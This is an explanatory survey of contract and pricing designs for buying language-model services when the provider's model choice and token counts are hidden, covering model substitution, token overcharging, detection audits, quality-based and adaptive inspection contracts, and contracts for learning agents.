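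*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) tested whether a principal could learn by trial what share to pay an agent that chooses between a smaller and a larger language model to solve mathematics problems. The principal tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds and settled on one close to the theoretical optimum. The agent was already trained and its behaviour was fixed, so it couldn't hold back effort to get better terms later, as a far-sighted vendor might.

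## Paying a language-model provider whose choice of model is hidden

A vendor hands over a classifier once, so the hospital can test the same program it will later use. With a language model, the hospital usually buys a service instead. It sends a doctor's notes to a provider, which runs a model on its own computers and returns a summary and a bill. The provider can run a different model for every request, so a good test result doesn't guarantee that later summaries will be good.

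Most providers charge a fixed price per token, which is a word or part of a word. The hospital picks a model from the price list, and its bill stays the same if the provider secretly runs a cheaper one. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, estimated that the electricity for a million tokens costs about 64 cents for a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 18 cents for one with 7 billion. A provider that bills for the large model and runs the small one therefore saves about 70 per cent of the electricity cost. A poor summary doesn't prove that the provider switched models, because good models write poor summaries too.

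This practice is known as model substitution. It is a hidden action, with the provider as the agent.

### Billing by the token

The provider also reports the number of tokens, and the hospital can't check that either. The same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*). If a model writes "Damascus" as "Dam" and "ascus", the provider can claim that it wrote "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and the hospital pays for four tokens instead of two.

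A regulator could require providers to publish the probability that the model gave to each token. Many services sample each token only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a cut-off, such as 95 per cent. If a reported token falls outside that group, the model can't have generated it, and the customer can contest the bill.

Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest division that passes this check is NP-hard, but a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding it. Their simple algorithm splits a few tokens, checks whether the result is plausible, and reports the true tokens if it isn't. They tested it on 600 prompts with a small Llama model, at a setting that makes the output unusually varied. It raised the bill by up to 11.2 per cent with a cut-off of 99 per cent, but by only 0.28 per cent with a cut-off of 90 per cent.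 The extra revenue exceeded the cost of running the check. The method was profitable at the varied settings used for creative writing, so a hospital that asks for predictable summaries is probably less exposed to it.

Charging by the character removes the provider's incentive to misreport how a text was divided into tokens. If two divisions of the same text had different prices, the provider would report the more expensive one, so the price must depend only on the text. Since a text can be divided into single characters, a price that is a sum over tokens must equal the sum of the prices of the characters. A provider can keep its average profit margin by setting the price per character to its old price per token times the average number of tokens per character, but it will then earn less on texts that need unusually many tokens.

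This doesn't stop model substitution, because the small model's characters cost the customer as much as the large model's.

### Detecting a substitute

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether customers can detect substitution themselves. One substitute they considered was a quantized version of the model, which stores its parameters less precisely to save memory and computation.

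Programs trained to tell the original model's text from the quantized model's were right about half the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of program had been right about 98 per cent of the time for unrelated models and about 80 per cent for larger and smaller models from one series. Asking the models about themselves didn't help either. Their answers often named the right family but were correct less than 5 per cent of the time on size or precision.

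A provider can also substitute another model for only some responses. For large models, a statistical comparison with text from a genuine copy had some power to detect a provider that used a quantized model for every response, but it did no better than chance when the provider used one for only 20 per cent of responses. Benchmark scores can also miss substitution, because a provider that recognises the questions can send them to the genuine model.

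Log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote, are much more sensitive. But the customer needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison, and the provider can withhold the log probabilities. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust solution because the chip can certify which model is running, though the provider has to agree to install it. In their trial, it reduced output by less than 3 per cent when the system handled 64 requests at once.

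Tests based on text alone have improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes one that looks for individual responses the claimed model would be unlikely to produce at any setting. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69 per cent chance of catching a provider that substituted 10 per cent of the responses, in 13 of 16 experimental settings. It raised a false alarm at most 6.9 per cent of the time on each of 26 honest services. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in provider charges. The customer needs a copy of the claimed model to score the responses on its own computer, so the test suits open models better than proprietary ones.

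*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that model substitution was widespread among the "shadow APIs" it audited, which are unofficial services people use when official access is restricted or too expensive. One service sold as GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a small open model. These findings don't show how common substitution is among official providers.

### Paying for quality without knowing the costs

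If the hospital can make substitution unprofitable, it doesn't need to detect it. In the setup of Saig and colleagues, the customer announces a payment for each possible quality score before sending any requests. The provider then picks a language model, and an automatic evaluator scores the response. The evaluator can be a set of pass-or-fail tests for code, or another language model acting as a judge for a summary.

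Both sides know how often each model gets each score, which they can learn from past data. Only the provider knows what the models cost to run. The customer wants the best model, which is also the most expensive, and knows only an upper limit *b* on how much more it costs than the cheapest.

Suppose the hospital checks whether each summary is accurate and complete, and the provider has three models:

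| Model | Cost per summary | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 cent | 0.5 |
| Medium | 2 cents | 0.7 |
| Large | 5 cents | 0.8 |

If the hospital knew these costs, it could get the provider to use the large model by paying 30 cents for every summary that passes. The large model raises the chance of payment by 0.1 over the medium one, so it earns the provider 3 cents more per summary on average, which just covers its extra cost. It earns 9 cents more than the small model and costs 4 cents more.

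Now suppose the hospital knows only that the large model costs at most 4 cents more than the cheapest. The medium model might then cost as little as the small one. If it did, the provider would save 4 cents by using it and lose only 3 cents in expected payments, so the hospital has to offer 40 cents instead of 30.

Saig and colleagues call a contract cost-robust if it makes the provider choose the best model under any costs within the limit *b*, provided that better models cost more. To build one, the customer assumes that all the other models cost the same and that the best one costs *b* more. A contract that works under these costs also works under any others the limit allows, because an alternative that costs more is less profitable for the provider.

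As with classifiers, the contract corresponds to a statistical test, but the test now has to distinguish the best model from several alternatives at once. For each alternative, the customer again adds up the two error probabilities. If *R* is the largest of these sums, the customer looks for the test with the smallest *R*, and the lowest possible budget is

*b* / (1 − *R*).

In the example, the medium model passes 70 per cent of the time and the large one fails 20 per cent of the time, so *R* is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 and the budget is 4/0.1 = 40 cents. If the customer instead wants to minimize the average payment, that payment is *b*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the highest ratio of an alternative model's chance of being paid to the best model's chance. Here *ρ* is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, so the average payment is 4/0.125 = 32 cents.

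Not knowing the costs can make the best contract simpler. MLRP is enough to make a threshold contract optimal among cost-robust contracts with the smallest budget, because the customer treats all the alternatives as equally cheap. It wasn't enough when the customer knew the costs of three levels of effort.

This simplicity can require a larger budget, though. In the earlier example of a classifier tested on ten records, the best contract needed a budget of 1.46. If the principal knew only that high effort cost at most 1 more than no effort, she would need 2.40. Saig and colleagues prove that the budget can rise by a factor of at most *b*/*a*, where *a* is the smallest gap between the cost of the best model and that of any alternative. In this example the limit is 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

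Paying for each response separately also deters the provider from using a cheaper model for only some responses. A provider that would lose money by using the medium model for every summary would also lose money by using it for one in ten, even though that is harder to detect. If the hospital instead paid for each batch in which a set number of summaries passed, a smaller budget might be enough, as with longer tests of a classifier. But the provider could then use a cheaper model for a few summaries with little risk of missing the target.

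### The measured price of robustness

Saig and colleagues calculated contracts that would get a provider to use the largest of its models, which had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For code, they used the CodeLlama models' pass rates on two sets of programming problems. When the client didn't know the provider's costs, the required payment rose by 14.9 per cent on the easier set, MBPP, and by 14.7 per cent on the harder one, HumanEval.

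The contracts for the easier problems were more expensive overall, because the smaller models do nearly as well on them as the large one.

For conversation, they used MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts for which the language model GPT-4 had scored each model's answers from 1 to 10. They required the payment never to fall as the score rises. The figures are in dollars per million tokens:

| Customer's aim | Costs known | Costs unknown | Increase |
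|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average payment | 4.19 | 4.82 | 15% |
| Lowest budget | 6.16 | 6.63 | 7.6% |

The paper gives the second increase as 1.7 per cent, which doesn't match its own budgets. The contract with the lowest budget pays nothing for the worst answers, a basic rate for most others and a premium for the best. The contract with the lowest average payment pays only for the best answers, as was the case for classifiers.

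Robustness was cheap here partly because the two smaller models cost nearly the same to run, 18 and 24 cents per million tokens, so treating their costs as equal introduced little error. Robustness could cost much more if the provider's models varied more in cost.

The hidden choice of model adds far more to the customer's bill. A customer who could dictate the model and reimburse the electricity would pay 64 cents per million tokens. Under the cheapest of these contracts, the customer pays $4.19 on average even when costs are known, more than six times as much. The comparison leaves out the provider's hardware and other costs, but it shows how much a customer may have to pay when a judge's scores barely separate good models from mediocre ones.

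### Choosing the model and the amount of computation

A provider can also save money by generating fewer tokens, although language models often solve problems better when they write out more reasoning first. Nanda Kishore Sreenivas and Kate Larson study the choice of model and the number of tokens together in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*. The customer sees neither, and pays the provider a share *s* of the value of the accuracy it delivers. Unlike in the previous setting, both sides know the costs.

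A model that spends *x* tokens on each question has an accuracy of

*M*(1 − *e*^(−*kx*)),

where *M* is the highest accuracy it can reach and *k* determines how fast it gets there. Let *c* be the cost of a token, measured in units of what one percentage point of accuracy is worth to the customer.

The provider adds tokens until the next one would earn it less than it costs, which happens when *sMke*^(−*kx*) = *c*. If we write *τ* for *c*/(*Mk*), the solution is

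*x* = ln(*s*/*τ*)/*k*.

The provider won't spend anything on a model unless the share exceeds *τ*. Above that, the accuracy is *M*(1 − *τ*/*s*), and the provider's profit is

*M*[*s* − *τ* − *τ* ln(*s*/*τ*)].

Suppose the more capable model has the higher *τ*, so that only the cheap model is profitable at low shares. As the share rises, the profit from each model grows at a rate equal to its accuracy. The capable model eventually becomes more accurate, and its profit then grows faster until it equals the cheap model's. The provider switches at the share *θ* where the two profits are equal. If *θ* is above 1, it never switches. If the capable model has the lower *τ*, the provider uses either that model or none.

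The customer keeps (1 − *s*)*M*(1 − *τ*/*s*). For a given model with its own *τ*, this is highest at *s* = √*τ*, but the customer can get that model only at shares where the provider chooses it. The best share for getting the cheap model is therefore the lower of √*τ* and *θ*, and for the capable model it is the higher of the two. The customer calculates what it would keep in each case and picks the share that leaves it with more.

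Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to six small open models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families, using mathematics problems from MATH and multiple-choice questions on many subjects from MMLU-Pro. The curves fitted closely once they allowed for an initial stretch of tokens in which a model gets nothing right. The provider also pays for these tokens, which lowers its profit by a fixed amount.

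For example, the Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters can reach about 50 and 82 per cent on the MATH problems. Sreenivas and Larson set the cost of a token at 0.005 for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger. The fitted curves then give these results:

| Customer pays | Model used | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Provider's profit | Customer's net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
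| 13.7% | 1 billion | 508 | 43.1% | 3.4 | 37.2 |
| 36% | 1 billion | 691 | 47.4% | 13.6 | 30.3 |
| 37% | 3 billion | 594 | 70.6% | 14.2 | 44.5 |

At a 36 per cent share, the provider would earn 13.5 from the larger model, slightly less than from the smaller one. At 37 per cent, it earns slightly more from the larger model, so it chooses that model and accuracy rises by 23 percentage points.

Raising the share from 13.7 to 36 per cent makes the customer worse off, because it only buys more tokens from a model that is already near its limit. The customer should either pay 13.7 per cent and accept the small model or pay just enough for the provider to switch. Paying for the switch is better here. The best share is about 36.3 per cent, which leaves the customer with 44.8, or 73 per cent of the first best of 61.7 that it would get by running the models itself at the same costs.

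If accuracy were worth ten times as much to the customer, the provider would switch to the better model at a share of only 3.6 per cent. The best share would then be about 7.2 per cent, because the customer would want to pay for extra reasoning as well as the better model.

The costs in these tests are not market prices. For most pairs, Sreenivas and Larson set the larger model's cost so that the provider would switch at some share below 100 per cent. The results therefore test whether the theory predicts the switching point correctly, but they don't show where that point would be in a real market.

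The experiments covered six pairs of models on MATH and eight on MMLU-Pro, and some pairs appeared in both. In each case, a simple learning program took the role of the provider for 2,000 rounds, trying different models and token limits under randomly chosen shares. In the ten cases where the theory predicted a switch between models, the program learned to switch at a share within about 16 per cent of the predicted one. In the other four, it learned to use the same model throughout, as predicted.

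The program's inputs included the logarithm of the share, which helped because that logarithm appears in the profit formula. A version without this input showed similar trends but needed more rounds. Three large language models also played the provider for the Llama pair and could learn from the last 20 rounds. They used the better model more often as the share rose, but two of them used it too often at low shares, and all three spent too few tokens.

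The customer learned its best share against a provider that had already finished learning, so the experiments don't show what happens when both learn at once.

### Proposals and market practice

These contracts are proposals, and neither Saig and colleagues nor Sreenivas and Larson name a provider that sells text for a share of its measured value or at a price tied to a quality score, though one may exist. The closest practice that Saig and colleagues describe is a free second attempt when the user is dissatisfied. They compare this to a threshold contract, since the user pays only for a response that is good enough. But the user decides what is good enough after seeing the response, while in their model both sides know the scoring rule in advance.

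Another obstacle is that the customer announces the contract in the theory, but in the market the provider alone sets the pricing rule, as Artola Velasco and colleagues note. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that payment for performance might still come about if a large customer, such as a healthcare company, negotiates it or a provider offers it to win business from its competitors.

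Either would have to decide how much to spend on evaluating the text and allow for customers who can leave at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that customers' ability to leave can undo the incentives of a standard contract.

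## Paying for closer checks, and the right to leave

A customer who pays by results can often pay less by measuring the results more accurately. In the example with three language models, the hospital paid 24 cents on average for a summary that cost the provider 5 cents, because its quality check barely separated the best model from the second best. But a more accurate check costs money. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig and colleagues study when an expensive, more accurate check is worth running if the customer also has a free, rough one.

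### Checking again only when it matters

Before the provider chooses a model, the customer announces an adaptive contract. The contract specifies which results of the free check lead to a second check, and how much the customer pays for each outcome.

Suppose the provider has a small model that costs 1 cent per summary and a large one that costs 5 cents. The large model's summaries pass a free automatic check 80 per cent of the time, and the small model's 60 per cent. The hospital can pay 8 cents to have a summary compared closely with the doctor's notes. The large model's summaries pass this careful check 90 per cent of the time and the small model's 60 per cent, whatever the result of the free check.

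| Careful check | What earns a payment | Payment | Average payment | Average cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Passing the free check | 20 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Always | Passing both | 11.1 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| After a pass on the free check | Passing both | 11.1 | 8 | 6.4 | 14.4 |

Amounts are in cents. In each row, the payment is just large enough to make the large model worth its extra 4 cents to the provider. Checking every summary carefully halves the average payment, but the checks cost as much as the hospital saves. The hospital does better if it skips the careful check for summaries that failed the free one, because it pays nothing for those anyway.

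The cost of checking can use up the whole gain from the work. In an example from Saig and colleagues, careful work costs the agent 1 and is worth 2 to the principal, while careless work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The signal the principal sees for free is the same either way, but she can pay 1 to inspect the work. If she inspects and pays the agent 1 for careful work, she spends 2 and receives 2. If she doesn't inspect, he has no reason to be careful, and she also gains nothing. In the first best, where she could dictate careful work, the gain would be 1. When results are free to observe, a suitable linear contract always leaves the principal with some of the gain.

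### Which results deserve a second check

Once the customer has decided which results of the free check to follow up, linear programming finds the best payments. Choosing those results is harder, because if the free check gives a score with 20 possible values, there are more than a million combinations to consider.

The problem is manageable when the provider has few models. With *n* models, some optimal contract has at most *n* − 1 nonzero payments. The customer has no reason to run a second check that can't lead to a payment, so it needs to follow up on at most *n* − 1 scores. With three models and 20 scores, that leaves 211 possible sets of scores to follow up on.

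Finding an optimal contract is also manageable when the two checks are independent, as when each runs on a fresh random sample of tasks. Saig and colleagues assume that both checks satisfy MLRP and that the customer wants the most expensive model. Under an optimal contract, the customer then follows up on at most one score, which leaves only 21 possibilities to try.

Outside these cases, they prove that getting within a constant factor of the customer's best net value is NP-hard. Their construction gives the provider one honest option and many shortcuts. The free check reveals only which of many kinds of task came up, and an inspection can detect each shortcut in only two of them. The customer must therefore choose kinds to inspect that together expose every shortcut. If we draw each kind of task as a point and each shortcut as a line joining its two kinds, the customer needs the smallest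 set of points that touches every line. This is the minimum vertex cover problem, which is known to be hard.

Independence isn't enough without MLRP. Finding the exact optimum is then NP-hard even if the second check simply repeats the first on new data.

### Why random checks have no best rate

The hospital could try to save more by running the careful check on only half of the summaries that pass the free one, chosen at random, and paying 22.2 cents instead of 11.1 when a summary passes both. The provider would expect the same pay as before from either model, so it would still use the large one. The hospital's average payment would stay at 8 cents, and the average cost of its checks would fall to 3.2 cents.

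It can keep checking less and paying more. If it checks one passing summary in 100 and pays $11.11, its total cost is 8.06 cents. If it checks one in 10,000 and pays $1,111, the total is barely above 8 cents. But it can't stop checking altogether, because then it would never pay and the provider would use the small model. For every contract of this kind, another with fewer checks and higher pay is slightly better, so there is no best one.

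Saig and colleagues consider these extreme contracts impractical, like the huge prize for a perfect test score. In the last example, the provider would be paid for only about one summary in 14,000. James Mirrlees had earlier found a similar problem in contracts without inspection. *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (2024) also uses random checks to save money, but its principal pays to see what the agent did rather than to learn more about the result.

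Saig and colleagues propose two restrictions, either of which ensures that a best contract exists. One is that a careful check may lower the payment but not raise it. This suits software, where a closer look is likely to uncover bugs. Under this restriction, the hospital's best contract pays 13.3 cents for a summary that passes the free check, unless it fails a careful check. The hospital carefully checks 62.5 per cent of the summaries that pass the free check, and its total cost is 14 cents, compared with 14.4 when it checked all of them.

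The other restriction is that the customer can promise payments but not a rate of checking. Under the one-in-100 contract, the hospital would never want to check, because a check costs it 8 cents plus about $10 in expected payment and skipping one costs nothing. The provider would foresee this and use the small model. Random checks are believable only if the hospital is equally willing to run one or skip it, so it must pay the provider as much for an unchecked summary as a check would have cost, including the average payment that follows a check. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) attributes a similar rule to Jost (1991), in which the principal either inspects or pays the agent the cost of the inspection.

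Under both restrictions, a large payment after a check makes unchecked work expensive too, so the customer can't keep raising that payment. The remaining benefit from random checks may be small. In an instance that Saig and colleagues solved numerically, the best contract cost 6.6 without randomness, 6.375 with random checks under the first restriction, and 6.315 under the second. Saig and colleagues leave open how large the saving can be, but it never exceeds the average cost of inspecting every result.

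### Experiments with answers and code

Saig and colleagues tested adaptive contracts on AlpacaEval, a collection of 805 prompts with answers from many language models. Their provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The free signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. A closer check, in which a person compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, cost 30 cents. The researchers assumed that an answer that won was worth $2 to the customer.

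On average, GPT-4o's answers were worth $1.08 and GPT-4o Mini's 88 cents. The 20-cent difference is too small to justify a human judge for every answer. Length alone doesn't help either, because the two models write long answers about equally often. The best adaptive contract sends only short answers to the judge and pays 47 cents for each one that wins. About 11 per cent of GPT-4o's answers are short. The contract pays 3 cents for each long answer without checking it.

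This is enough to make the provider use GPT-4o, and the customer nets $1.00 per answer. That is 14 per cent more than under the best of four alternatives: a flat price, payment by length, a human judge for every answer, and both measures for every answer. The provider also gains, because it is paid about 5 cents for an answer that costs it less than half a cent. When Saig and colleagues redrew the prompts at random, the adaptive contract did better about 90 per cent of the time, usually by 1.5 to 21 per cent.

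They acknowledge that a provider could manipulate a contract based on length. The payments here give it a strong reason to try. If the provider tuned GPT-4o Mini to write only short answers, and these won as often as the model's short answers do now, the provider would collect about 18 cents per answer instead of 4.5.

The second experiment used SWE-Bench, in which models try to fix reported bugs in real software and automatic tests check whether they succeeded. The customer wants GPT-5, which succeeds 65 per cent of the time. GPT-5 mini succeeds 60 per cent of the time at about an eighth of the cost. The customer runs two tests first and may then run eight more. As tests became more expensive, the best policy changed from running the extra eight after two passes to running them after two failures, and then to not running them at all.

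The published success rates and costs show why. The totals below are in units in which running GPT-5 costs 140, and they leave out the two initial tests:

| When the customer runs eight more tests | Total if a test costs 50 | If it costs 125 | If it costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two passes | 386 | 639 | 1,907 |
| After two failures | 428 | 502 | 869 |
| Never | 797 | 797 | 797 |

GPT-5 passes both initial tests 42 per cent of the time but fails both only 12 per cent, so following up failures requires fewer tests than following up passes.

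But that policy would make a strange commercial contract, because the provider earns money only if its model fails the first two tests and then passes the other eight. GPT-5 does this about 0.4 per cent of the time, so the prize has to be about 97,000. A provider that knew which tests came first would fail them on purpose.

Saig and colleagues also varied the number of tests. At a cost of 125 per test, the cheapest design had 3 initial tests and 17 further ones. When they made the test results correlated, it was still optimal to follow up on at most one initial score, but the contracts became more expensive because correlated tests provide less new information.

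### When the customer can leave at any time

Under a contract for a fixed amount of work, the provider knows when the relationship will end. But customers usually buy AI services by subscription or pay as they go, and they can cancel after a bad week or once they have what they need. Velasevic and colleagues therefore look for contracts that make the provider prefer the better model under every stopping rule, which is any rule the customer might use to decide when to leave based on the results so far.

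Common payment schemes fail this requirement. A subscription, like any flat fee, encourages the provider to cut costs, as *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) also points out. Paying for each success fails too if the customer leaves after the first one. The provider then collects one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lower cost per success, however large the payment. In data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, based on 50 coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds about 1.2 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but costs 3.4 times as much.

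A contract that pays only if every task succeeds does not work when the customer leaves after the first failure, because the contract then never pays anything.

A limit on the number of tasks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the customer stays for at most two tasks. The good model succeeds three times in four and costs the provider 1 per task, while the cheap one succeeds one time in four and costs nothing. The customer pays 2 if it leaves after one successful task, 4 if it leaves after two, and nothing if any task has failed. These payments are just enough to make the provider use the good model if the customer always stays for one task, or always for two. But if the customer leaves as soon as a task succeeds, the provider earns 0.25 on average with the good model and 0.5 with the cheap one.

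### Turning evidence into a payment

Researchers face a related problem when they keep collecting data until a result looks significant, because ordinary tests will then too often find an effect that isn't there. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe tests that stay valid no matter when the researcher stops, and explain them in terms of gambling.

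A gambler starts with 1 and bets against a claim, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, then on average he ends up with at most 1, whatever rule he uses to decide when to stop. Statisticians call a running measure of evidence with this property an e-process, and a large value is evidence against the claim.

Here the claim is that the provider uses the good model, and the gambler bets that it uses the cheap one. With the best bets, his wealth equals the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under the cheap model divided by their probability under the good one. In the example, each success multiplies this ratio by (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3 and each failure multiplies it by (3/4)/(1/4) = 3. If the provider really uses the good model, the average factor is

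3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 3 = 1,

so the gambler's wealth stays at 1 on average.

Velasevic and colleagues prove that the contract with the smallest budget pays a fixed sum if the likelihood ratio is at most 1 when the customer leaves, and nothing otherwise. In the example, the provider gets paid if there have been at least as many successes as failures. If the customer may stay for up to five tasks, the sum must be about 7.6. One run might go like this:

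| Task | Result | Likelihood ratio | Payment if the customer leaves now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 1/3 | 7.6 |
| 2 | Failure | 1 | 7.6 |
| 3 | Failure | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | Success | 1 | 7.6 |
| 5 | Success | 1/3 | 7.6 |

The customer pays only once, when it leaves.

For each stopping rule, the smallest sufficient budget is again the extra expected cost divided by the total variation distance, both calculated up to when the customer leaves. The contract has to work for every rule, so its budget is the largest of these amounts. If the customer always stayed for all five tasks, a budget of 6.3 would be enough. The required budget is largest for a customer who leaves as soon as successes and failures are equal. The results are then equally likely under both models, so the payment for them gives the provider no reason to use the good one.

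Even with five tasks, there are 458,329 stopping rules. Velasevic and colleagues avoid checking them all by working backwards from the last task. For each number of successes and failures, they calculate whether the provider would gain more from the cheap model if the customer left at once or stayed. Sequences of results with the same counts need only one calculation, so the work grows with the square of the number of tasks.

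The contract makes the provider prefer the good model, but it doesn't guarantee the provider a profit. In the example the provider does profit, because the cheap model costs nothing, so it can't lose money, and the good model earns the provider more. If the cheap model had running costs, the provider might also need a fixed fee, which wouldn't affect its choice of model.

### Bad luck and missing information

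An honest provider can still go unpaid through bad luck. In the five-task example, if the customer leaves as soon as failures outnumber successes, the provider of the good model goes unpaid about 31 per cent of the time.

The customer can be more lenient by paying unless the ratio exceeds 1/*α*, for some *α* below 1. Ville's inequality, which limits how often a gambler can grow rich by betting against a true claim, then ensures that an honest provider misses its payment with probability at most *α*, whatever the stopping rule. The customer needs a larger budget, because a cheating provider also gets paid more often.

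The contract can't be so lenient that it forgives a failure on the first task. If it did, a customer who left after one task would always pay, and the provider would have no reason to use the good model. For the two Claude models, a first failure multiplies the ratio by only about 1.28, so *α* has to stay above 0.78. This gives a weak guarantee, that an honest provider will miss its payment at most 78 per cent of the time. The formal model does allow a month's work to count as one step, which would provide more evidence before the customer could leave.

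To calculate the likelihood ratio, the customer must know how often both models succeed. If it knows only the promised success rate *s*₀, it can start at 1 and multiply after each task by

1 + *λ*(*s*₀ − *s*),

where *s* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *λ* is a stake that it chooses beforehand. With *s*₀ = 0.75 and *λ* = 2, a success multiplies the total by 0.5 and a failure by 2.5. A stake of 8/3 gives exactly the factors 1/3 and 3 from before. A provider that keeps its promised success rate has the same protection against bad luck as under the likelihood ratio. But to find a payment large enough to deter the cheap model, the customer still needs to know both models' costs and success rates.

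The provider may also have other models to switch to. In a made-up case, Velasevic and colleagues found that a contract designed to deter the provider from using one cheap model doesn't necessarily deter it from using another that is both less accurate and more expensive. With the leaderboard data, a contract they designed to obtain Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than Claude 3.7 Sonnet also deterred the provider from using any other Claude model on the leaderboard.

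## When the agent is itself a learning system

An agent who can calculate his best response changes his behaviour as soon as the contract changes. An agent who learns by trial and error reacts more slowly, because he judges each choice by what it has earned so far. A principal who knows this can profit from the delay. When the agent is a language model, it is unclear whether a payment described in its instructions affects its behaviour at all.

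### How a principal can exploit slow learning

A learning method has no regret if, over enough rounds, it earns the agent about as much per round as he would have earned by always taking the best single action. He doesn't need to know the contract or the probabilities in advance. Many common no-regret methods are "mean-based", which means they keep a running total of what each action would have earned and rarely choose one whose total is well below the highest. But the no-regret guarantee only compares the agent's earnings with those from a fixed action, so it doesn't ensure that he reacts quickly when the contract changes.

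Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, work out the best sequence of contracts against a mean-based agent. Suppose the vendor updates the hospital's classifier every month, and a successful update is worth 12 to the hospital. With amounts multiplied by 12, their example looks like this:

| Effort | Chance of success | Cost | Average profit with a bonus of 8 | Average profit with no bonus |
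|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Careful | 1 | 6 | 2 | −6 |

If the hospital never changes the bonus, it can net at most 4 a month, either by paying 4 per success for moderate effort or 8 per success for careful work.

Suppose the relationship lasts 100 months. The hospital pays slightly more than 8 a month for the first 50 months and nothing after that. The vendor works carefully for those 50 months and earns 2 a month. By then, careful and moderate effort both have running totals of about 100, while no effort has a total of 0. When the payments stop, the total for careful effort falls by 6 a month and the total for moderate effort by 2. The vendor therefore switches to moderate effort until month 100, when the total for moderate effort reaches zero. In the last 50 months the hospital gets work worth 6 a month without paying, so it averages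 5 a month over the whole relationship.

The vendor earns 100 in the first half and loses 100 in the second, so he ends with nothing. A constant bonus of 8 would have left him 2 a month. Compared with that contract, the hospital gains only half of what he loses, because he does less careful work in the second half. Compared with a constant bonus of 4, which would also have left him with nothing, the hospital gains and he is no worse off.

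Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. They prove that no other sequence does better if the work can only succeed or fail, or if the principal uses only linear contracts. A mean-based agent in effect responds to the average contract so far. In the example, the average bonus is 8 until month 50 and then falls, reaching 4 in month 100. If the hospital paid some of the money later, the average would be lower in the meantime, and the vendor would reduce his effort sooner. The best free-fall contract starts and ends at points where the agent is indifferent between two actions, so with *n* actions the principal needs to compare at most about *n*² candidates.

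The agent can also end up better off. Suppose a successful update is worth 80, and the vendor can succeed with probability 1/8 at a cost of 1, with probability 1/2 at a cost of 25, or for certain at a cost of 61. The best constant bonus is 8, which induces the lowest effort. The hospital nets 9 a month and the vendor breaks even. If the hospital instead pays 72 for 80 months and nothing for 10, it averages 11.6 a month and the vendor averages 7. The vendor earns 11 in each of the first 80 months and loses 25 in each of the last 10. Prolonging the free fall would not help the hospital, because the vendor would then drop to the lowest effort, which brings the hospital only 10 a month. Guruganesh and colleagues show that such cases persist under small changes in the numbers. In one family of examples with *n* actions, the combined payoff grows by a factor of order *n* and the agent's by a factor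 of order log *n*.

An agent can protect himself by using a stricter method, called no-swap-regret learning. For each action he has used, he also checks whether another would have done better in those same rounds. In the first example, the vendor would notice that he could have saved 2 a month by doing nothing in the months when he made moderate effort. The principal can't get more from such an agent than she would from the best constant contract. But this method would hurt the vendor in the second example, where the best constant contract leaves him with nothing.

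The principal also needs to know when the relationship will end. If the first relationship lasted 200 months instead of 100 and the hospital kept paying nothing, the vendor would stop working after month 100 and the hospital's average would fall to 2.5. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that if the possible end dates are spread widely enough, no sequence of contracts can guarantee more than a slight improvement on the best constant contract. The simulated provider in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* also learned by trial, but it faced randomly chosen shares, not a customer trying to exploit how it learned.

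### Contracts for a job with many steps

Delegated work often has several steps, and the outcome of one affects the next. Computer scientists model such a job as a Markov decision process. In each state, the agent's action determines how likely each outcome is, and the outcome determines the chances of each next state. Reinforcement learning is the standard way for a program to learn from rewards how to act well in such a process. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024), the principal offers a new contract in each state. She sees the outcomes but not the actions, and she doesn't commit to later contracts.

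Commitment would help the principal. In the two-step example, with amounts multiplied by 90, success in each step is worth 140 to her. Careful work costs the agent 72 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while idleness costs nothing and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. A bonus of 90 for success is just enough to make careful work worthwhile. With that bonus, the principal expects 126 − 81 = 45 per step, or 90 over both steps, compared with 14 per step from an idle agent who is paid no bonus.

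She could do better by threatening to offer no bonus in the second step if the first one fails. The agent would then have to succeed in the first step to get the expected profit of 9 in the second, so a first bonus of 81 would be enough, and she would expect about 95 in total. But if the first step fails, she prefers to offer 90 again, because she expects 45 if the agent works and only 14 if it doesn't. An agent who foresees this will ignore the threat. Ivanov and colleagues therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every contract is the principal's best choice at the moment she offers it.

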